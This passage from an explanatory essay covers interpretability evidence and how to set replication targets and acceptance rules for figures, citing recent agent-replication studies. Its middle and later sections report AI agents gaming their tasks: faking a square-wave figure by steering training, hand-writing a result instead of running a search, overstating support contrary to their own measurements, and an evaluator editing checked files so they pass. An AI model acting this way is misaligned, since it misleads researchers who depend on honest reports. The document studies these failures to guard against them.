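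That result shows that the line break had little control over the rhyme, but it doesn't rule out a plan, since the original rhyming word was still in the text and the model could have used it. In these small models, the claim that one position matters had to be narrowed, because random features peaked at the same position. The claim that the line break holds the plan failed. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the original finding extends, not a refutation.

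Model size may explain the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from activations in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed, a pattern that emerged in the larger models. But probes can't show that a model uses this information, so the result doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

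Steering has its own confounds. *What's the plan?* (2026) changed whole rhyme families instead of single words, and it notes that words in a family can share their last token. An intervention might then replace a spelling instead of a rhyme, so the researchers also looked at single-token words separately.

Rhyme may also be an unusually convenient example. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for similar planning sites in code and in writing about food, but the transcoders had no distinct groups of features for either subject, so the method could not be applied. Published evidence about planning will therefore come disproportionately from cases where a transcoder has clear features.

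### Scoring the names

Several projects now use language models to describe the groups. *ADAG* (2026) gives a model passages that mark the tokens with the most influence on a group, and the model proposes a description. A second model tests the description by using it alone to predict which tokens should be marked, and the description scores well if the predictions are right. A description that passes this test may still be wrong about how the group affects later features, so *ADAG* describes the outputs separately.

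*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* includes a control for interventions on named groups of features. It compares each group with random features that belong to no named group, matched for number and distribution across layers. If changing the "Texas" group alters the answer and changing its matched control does not, the effect is specific to the group. Testing whether the name is accurate requires a further comparison, such as whether the group also affects questions about Texas that don't involve its capital.

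A score can also measure how interesting a graph is, rather than accuracy. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rates each graph from 1 to 10 on five aspects of this, such as hidden intermediate steps or unexpected mechanisms, and cites named groups to justify each rating. The ratings could help a researcher sort through thousands of graphs. But the model treats the names as correct, so a wrong name that implies a surprising mechanism could raise a graph's ratings.

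### What to ask for with a graph

A reader first needs the completeness and replacement scores from before pruning, along with the number of features active per token. These scores show how much the transcoder captured, while scores from after pruning also depend on how much the researcher cut. If the argument relies on a simplified diagram, the same scores for the groups in that diagram would show how much of the influence the diagram leaves out.

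A reader also needs to know how many prompts the researchers tried and what share showed the pattern. For the rhyme, they could draw 100 opening lines at random and count those with a feature for the eventual rhyming word at the line break. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as such a feature, as Hanna and Ameisen did with their rule. If 50 of the 100 had one, the true share would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent.

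Interventions should be tested on prompts that were not used to build the explanation. The researchers could choose the layers and steering strength using half of the poems, then apply them unchanged to the other half, with matched random features as a control. They should count changes to the rhyme separately from changes to the words before it, because a feature that only promotes its own word can change the rhyme.

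To test the labels, someone who hasn't seen the graph should name the features from their examples, ideally including weak responses as well as the strongest. A second person, given only those names and the prompt, could then predict what suppressing each group of features will do. If their predictions are no better with the real names than with the same names shuffled among the groups, the interpretation based on the labels has no support, though the arrows may still be accurate.

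## Choosing and judging a figure as a replication target

Anyone who replicates a paper has to decide what to reproduce before running any code. A *replication target* is one result from the paper, and its *acceptance rule* is the condition, fixed before anyone judges the new result, under which the target counts as reproduced. "Reproduce the heatmap on page 4" is a poor target, because a replicator can match the heatmap's appearance without testing the claim that the authors based on it. A figure makes a valid target if the replicator can write down:

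- the claim, in words that a measurement could contradict;
- the exact model and inputs;
- an acceptance rule fixed in advance;
- a control that could fail;
- evidence that the method described in the paper produced the new result.

### Why a matching figure is not enough

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) presents a workflow called Paper-replication, which most of this list follows. An AI agent receives a paper's text and data but not the authors' code, lists the paper's results as targets, and rebuilds the method. For each target, it must save the new output, a record of the run that produced it, and a comparison with the published result. It must also link the output to the code, the settings and the passages in the paper that justify them, and include the result in a final report. A newly generated figure doesn't count as evidence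 by itself, because an agent might have copied the original or drawn a lookalike.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes similar cases. One target was a figure in which trained networks generate a regular square wave. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used the starting weights and extra training objectives to push its network towards the wave, then picked a moment in training when the output looked right. Another target showed the results of an evolutionary search for better coding agents. The AI agent skipped the search and wrote the supposedly discovered coding agent by hand. A reader who saw only the new figures might have accepted both replications.

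The original figure may not match the described method either. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, had agents reproduce one result from each of 60 quantum-computing studies and found that the text, code and results were inconsistent in 18 of them. One figure was supposed to show the variance of a similarity score that lies between 0 and 1. The variance of such a score can't exceed 0.25, but the plotted values went up to 0.49. The released code calculated the variance of a different quantity, and rerunning it did not recover the published values. An agent that calculated the right variance would have failed a visual comparison with this figure.

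Hans and Bilionis's workflow compares the new result with the paper but does not require a control, so a faithful copy of a misleading figure passes. Rerunning Park and colleagues' original analysis of animal words would probably have reproduced its triangles exactly, but critics also got triangles from meaningless categories. Interpretability claims therefore need a control as well as a comparison with the published result.

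Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, fixed their controls before any agent started work. Each agent searches 131,072 SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The test passages stay hidden from the agent and include difficult cases, such as English text about Portuguese. To measure the feature's effect on the output, the researchers add its direction to the model's activations, and another language model rates how strongly the output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The score is

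100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

where T_f is the average rating with the feature added, T_base the rating for the unaltered model, and T_random the rating with a random direction of the same length. Ratings of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.7 would give a score of 45, and a feature that did no better than the random direction would score 0.

The best agent score for separating Portuguese-type passages from the others was 92.9, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. On the test of effects, the best agent score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Top-activating examples give roughly the information in the first test, so a reader relying on them would have missed most of the gap in the second.

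### Four kinds of acceptance rule

Hans and Bilionis divide targets into four kinds, according to what the paper claims. The examples here apply their scheme to interpretability figures.

| Kind of target | Example | What the acceptance rule specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | A head's average weight on the preceding token | A measure of the difference and a tolerance |
| Distributional | The spread of a patching effect across prompts | Which properties of the distribution must agree, and how closely |
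| Structural | The months forming a closed ring in calendar order | The relationships that must appear |
| Visual | People finding one kind of feature visualization clearer than another | The two images and how to compare them |

For numeric and distributional targets, the workflow rejects evidence that is only visual. For a structural target, the agent has to explain which properties agree with the paper and which don't, with numbers where possible. The same figure can be a different type of target depending on the claim. "The months look circular" would be a visual target, but a replicator can make it structural by checking the order of the months and whether the gap between December and January is about as wide as the others.

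The agent chooses each rule itself, using any accuracy stated in the paper, and has to record it before judging the output. This stops an agent from relaxing the rule after a failure, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing a lenient rule at the start. Hans and Bilionis could see how much the choice varied because they ran the workflow three times on each of four papers:

| Paper | Targets listed in each run | Claims given the same kind of rule in all three runs |
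|---|---|---|
| Discovering equations from data | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Inferring physical fields | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| Physics-informed networks, part I | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Physics-informed networks, part II | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |

For the two papers on physics-informed networks, agents sometimes treated the same claim as numeric in one run and structural in another. A structural rule is often easier to satisfy, since a curve can have the right shape but the wrong values. The success rate also depends on the number of targets. The run with 25 targets split a composite figure into its panels, so one failed panel would have left 96 per cent of its targets reproduced. Another run treated the whole figure as one of eight targets, so the same failure would have left 88 per cent reproduced.

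All 158 targets across the twelve runs counted as reproduced, but this is less impressive given that the workflow marked a run as complete only when every target matched, and repeated prompts told the agent to continue until then. Hans and Bilionis also applied their own thresholds, based mostly on the accuracy reported in the papers, to 39 numerical results. Two results that had passed under the agents' own rules fell outside these thresholds: a solution with an error of 4.8 per cent against a threshold of 1 per cent, and a coefficient that was off by 16.4 per cent against a threshold of 10 per cent.

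Researchers should not set the acceptance rule for their own work. If the original paper reports an accuracy or a spread across repeated runs, that is the natural source for a tolerance. Interpretability papers often report neither for a figure, so the replicator has to justify a threshold from the wording of the claim. For example, "most of its attention" implies more than half.

Sometimes a replicator has good reason to change a target after a failed attempt. In one of Du and colleagues' cases, the original paper reported a silhouette score, which measures how well groups are separated on a scale from −1 to 1, of about 0.59. The agent got 0.29, and the published procedure gave only 0.24 on the authors' own data because the paper had left out two steps. An expert then rewrote the task to ask for the paper's qualitative conclusion, which the agent reproduced. The rewritten task is reasonable,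 but it is a different target, so the original claim should be judged to have narrowed.

### What "qualitatively correct" includes

Three recent projects grade replications very differently. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest. It has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, whose authors helped write the tasks and supplied a tolerance for each answer. The benchmark removes the figures from the papers and hides the results, and an agent gets credit for a task only if every number it submits is within tolerance.

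One of these tasks turns a visual claim into a numeric one. The original analysis found three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, which a reader would normally see in a plot. The agent has to report the location of each peak and both ends of its 90 per cent interval, nine numbers in all. If each number had an independent 95 per cent chance of being within tolerance, all nine would pass only 63 per cent of the time. Requiring all nine to pass is demanding, but it prevents a replicator from succeeding just by drawing a curve with three peaks.

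Falck and colleagues' collection, Replica, instead uses individual figures as replication targets. Each of its 310 tasks, drawn from 100 papers, removes one results figure and gives an agent an hour to reproduce it. A language model writes a grading guide for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the guide follows the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges. An AI judge then compares the original and reproduced figures, inspects the code and can rerun it. It gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for visual match, support for the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity.

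Falck and colleagues state that reproducing the plot perfectly is not the same as a successful replication, and their scoring reflects this by giving visual match only a fifth of the total. But because the judge averages the five scores, a run that scored 0 for testing the right experiment could in principle still get 0.8 overall. Requiring a minimum score on that item would be safer when deciding whether a claim held up.

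The judge's rankings also match each other more closely than they match those of human experts. Falck and colleagues measured agreement between rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.66 between two rankings by the judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and 0.19 between the judge and the experts. If there were no ties, the rankings put about 83, 65 and 60 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so typical agreement may be higher. Even so, experts who could see the original figure, the new one and the code often disagreed about which replication was better.

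The third project produced the widest gap between a strict standard and a loose one. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave an AI agent 111 computational physics papers to reproduce and graded the results in four tiers. Of the 110 papers that could be graded, only 6 reached the top tier, "exact", but 100 (90.9 per cent) reached at least the second tier, "qualitatively correct".

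Both labels are somewhat misleading. The top tier required every claim the agent attempted to fall within a tolerance the agent had set. The second tier allowed small numerical differences as long as the underlying mechanism was the same. Agents also decided which claims were in scope, and the grades covered only those claims.

Of 571 numerical claims, 76 per cent came within 5 per cent of the published value, and the median difference was 0.9 per cent. But the papers averaged about five claims, and one miss could keep a paper out of the top tier. If each claim had an independent 76 per cent chance of coming within 5 per cent, only about a quarter of papers with five claims would have all five within that range.

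Someone who compared the figures by eye would probably have trouble separating the top two tiers and might report success for all 100 papers. When a replicator says that a figure "looks the same", the result has usually met only the looser standard. Whether that is good enough depends on the claim. For tungsten disulphide, the agent calculated a split of 429 millielectronvolts between two energy bands, where the paper reported 571. A plot would show two separate bands in both cases, so the replication would support the claim that the bands split, but not the published size of the split. The paper's value may be the wrong one, since experiments give 400 to 410.

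Similarly, an attention heatmap can show a clear stripe whether the average weight on the preceding token is 0.45 or 0.9. Either heatmap would qualitatively replicate a previous-token pattern, but only an average of 0.9 supports the claim that most of the head's attention goes to that token.

Visual comparison can also miss differences in structure. The agents in Huang's study overlooked topological differences between plots of energy bands and often misread plotted values. In 61 sessions that Huang inspected, no agent opened a figure it had just made, noticed a problem and redrew it. The agents all used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. An acceptance rule that lists the features to check would help a person or an agent.

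### When the published label is the standard

In interpretability, the result to reproduce is often a label, such as "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues re-tested head 2.6 while studying whether an AI agent could reproduce such labels. They took six circuit analyses from earlier papers, each with a list of components and the experts' account of what each component does. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components and 20 example prompts, ran its own experiments on each component, and described the component's role. Claude then sorted the components into groups, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the experts'.

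The agent did fairly well, though it seldom agreed with the experts completely. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well. The comparison covered only the final answers, so it did not measure whether the agent designed better experiments.

Some of the disagreements came from the published labels. In one circuit, LLaMA-7B reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in one of them. The original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, and only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object at least half the time. If there were seven boxes, as in one of their example prompts, a random choice would be right 14 per cent of the time, and 37 of the heads did better than that. The label therefore loosely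 fits the group but is misleading for some heads. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object in only 17 per cent of cases, and its output most strongly favoured a wrong object from the list in 66 per cent. An agent that gave this head a different label would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

Matching a label also proves little if the agent already knew it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, without letting it run experiments, it named the groups of heads and many of the individual heads in them. During its earlier analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and its descriptions mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, it did not recall the paper but guessed a mechanism broadly like the paper's from one example.

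To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed each result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Accuracy on the John-and-Mary task fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Accuracy changed little below that level, which could mean that the agent was drawing on memory or that it could still see the pattern through the noise. A sharper test would give the agent one head's results labeled with another head's number. If the agent then described the head that has that number in the published paper, instead of the one in the data, it would be relying on memory.

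Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it passes on, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average of the two changes served as the distance between the heads. For each head, the silhouette score is

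s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A grouping's score is the average over its heads. In the table, the random groupings have the same group sizes as those made by the AI systems.

| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
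| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The heads in the sixth circuit all belong to one published group, so there are no groups to separate. The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that they reflect real similarities between heads. But none of their scores is high, and their score on the colour task is close to zero. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three tasks, but it was the best of fifteen runs, so this comparison favours the agent.

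Groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the experts' groups on four of the five tasks. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the rank correlation was 0.03. The test can show whether heads belong together but not whether their labels are correct, because two interchangeable heads would stay close together even if a researcher had described both incorrectly.

### What rerunning the work reveals

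Bai and colleagues checked 30 pieces of interpretability research with MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads the report and runs the code. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by people. Over 90 per cent of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

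A single failed item on the checklist was enough to count towards the 90 per cent figure, and the items included code that did not run and code that was needlessly repetitive. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nine results in ten were wrong. The researchers also ran every check three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed each time. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound item, and the runs were independent, a sound item would fail 27 per cent of the time.

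In one replication, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of a circuit and those of the full model, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The values differed because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples. If each example contributed one point, the 95 per cent interval around 0.66 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.85, so the two values would be compatible. The failure was that the original agent did not disclose its choice of inputs, which a reader could not have found from a scatter plot in the report.

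Other reports contradicted their own measurements. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the known John-and-Mary circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. Another agent claimed that a circuit was important even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. This agent had run a suitable control but ignored the result in its conclusion.

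Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its judgements agreed with the experts' more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for versions that could not run the code. Calculation also mattered in Huang's results, where agents made 85 of their 88 substantive criticisms of the physics papers only after a calculation. Those papers had already passed peer review, which had probably removed many of the errors that a careful reader could find.

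Each output had only one human reviewer, who was one of the paper's authors, so the 80 per cent agreement is a rough estimate. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass. A replicator who uses such a system should keep the acceptance rule and the original files where the system can't change them.

### A target record for a previous-token head

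Suppose the ferry heatmap shows head 4.11 in GPT-2 small and is captioned "a previous-token head". Earlier researchers called this head a previous-token head in the John-and-Mary circuit but a "fuzzy" one in a circuit for acronyms, where it links each word to the word before. The record therefore has to specify whether the caption means the previous token or the previous word.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
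| Claim | On English prose, the head gives most of its attention to the immediately preceding token, whatever the words are, and few other heads do so as strongly |
| Model | GPT-2 small, released weights; layer 4, head 11, counting from zero |
| Inputs | 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, each from a different document, drawn at random from a named collection of prose; a start-of-text marker before each |
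| Statistic | Average weight on the preceding token at positions 11 to 128, first within each passage and then across passages, with a 95% interval |
| Null for word meaning | The same passages with their tokens in random order |
| Null for distinctiveness | The same average for the other 143 heads |
| Threshold | The whole interval is above 0.5 on the original passages and on the shuffled ones, and no more than six other heads score higher on the original passages |
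| Evidence of method | Code, software versions, random seed and the average for every passage; the code must also reproduce the ferry heatmap to within 0.01 in every cell |
| Held up | The head meets every part of the threshold |
| Narrowed | The interval is above 0.5 on the original passages, but the head fails one or both comparisons; or it is above 0.5 only for tokens that begin a word, or only for tokens that continue one |
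| Failed | Any other result |

The statistic is an average because "most of its attention" is a claim about attention weight. The share of positions at which the preceding token ranks first is also worth reporting, but it shouldn't decide the verdict. The comparison with the other heads offers some protection if the author chose this head from 144 because its heatmap looked striking.

Shuffling the tokens removes the grammar that could have produced the stripe in the ferry heatmap. If the average fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the claim would apply only to text in its natural order. The drop would not prove that the head follows grammar, because shuffled text is unlike the model's training data.

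Reproducing the original heatmap confirms that the replicator has the right model and head and has prepared the text in the same way, but it adds no evidence for the general claim. If the heatmaps don't match, perhaps because the authors counted heads from one instead of zero, the replicator should find the cause before giving any verdict.

The thresholds, 0.5 and six other heads, are open to argument, but they have to be settled before the measurement. This is difficult for a head that other people have already measured, such as head 2.6. In that case, someone who hasn't seen the earlier results should set the threshold, or the replicator should derive it from the wording of the claim and explain how.

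The record covers only generality. A claim that the model uses this head would be a separate target.

### When a picture can be the target

Hans and Bilionis allow a visual target when the output's appearance is part of the claim. For example, a claim that one method produces clearer feature visualizations is about what people see, so viewers' judgements are the right measurement. The acceptance rule should still set the number of viewers and the share who must prefer the new method, and the viewers shouldn't know which method produced each image.

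A visual target can also be reasonable when a pattern is new and nobody has found a statistic that captures it. The replicator could then use a lineup, in which viewers try to pick the real plot out of a set of null plots. Before anyone looks, the replicator should record how the null plots will be generated and how many viewers must choose correctly. A successful lineup would support the claim that the data contain an unusual pattern, but not any particular explanation of it.

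If a paper contains only an image, a replicator may have no numbers to compare with. The replicator can still record what has to match, such as the order of the groups along an axis or the layer where a patching effect peaks. This makes much of the target structural. A replicator who has the original values has little reason to rely on appearance, because comparing the cells of two heatmaps takes less effort than asking people whether the heatmaps look alike.
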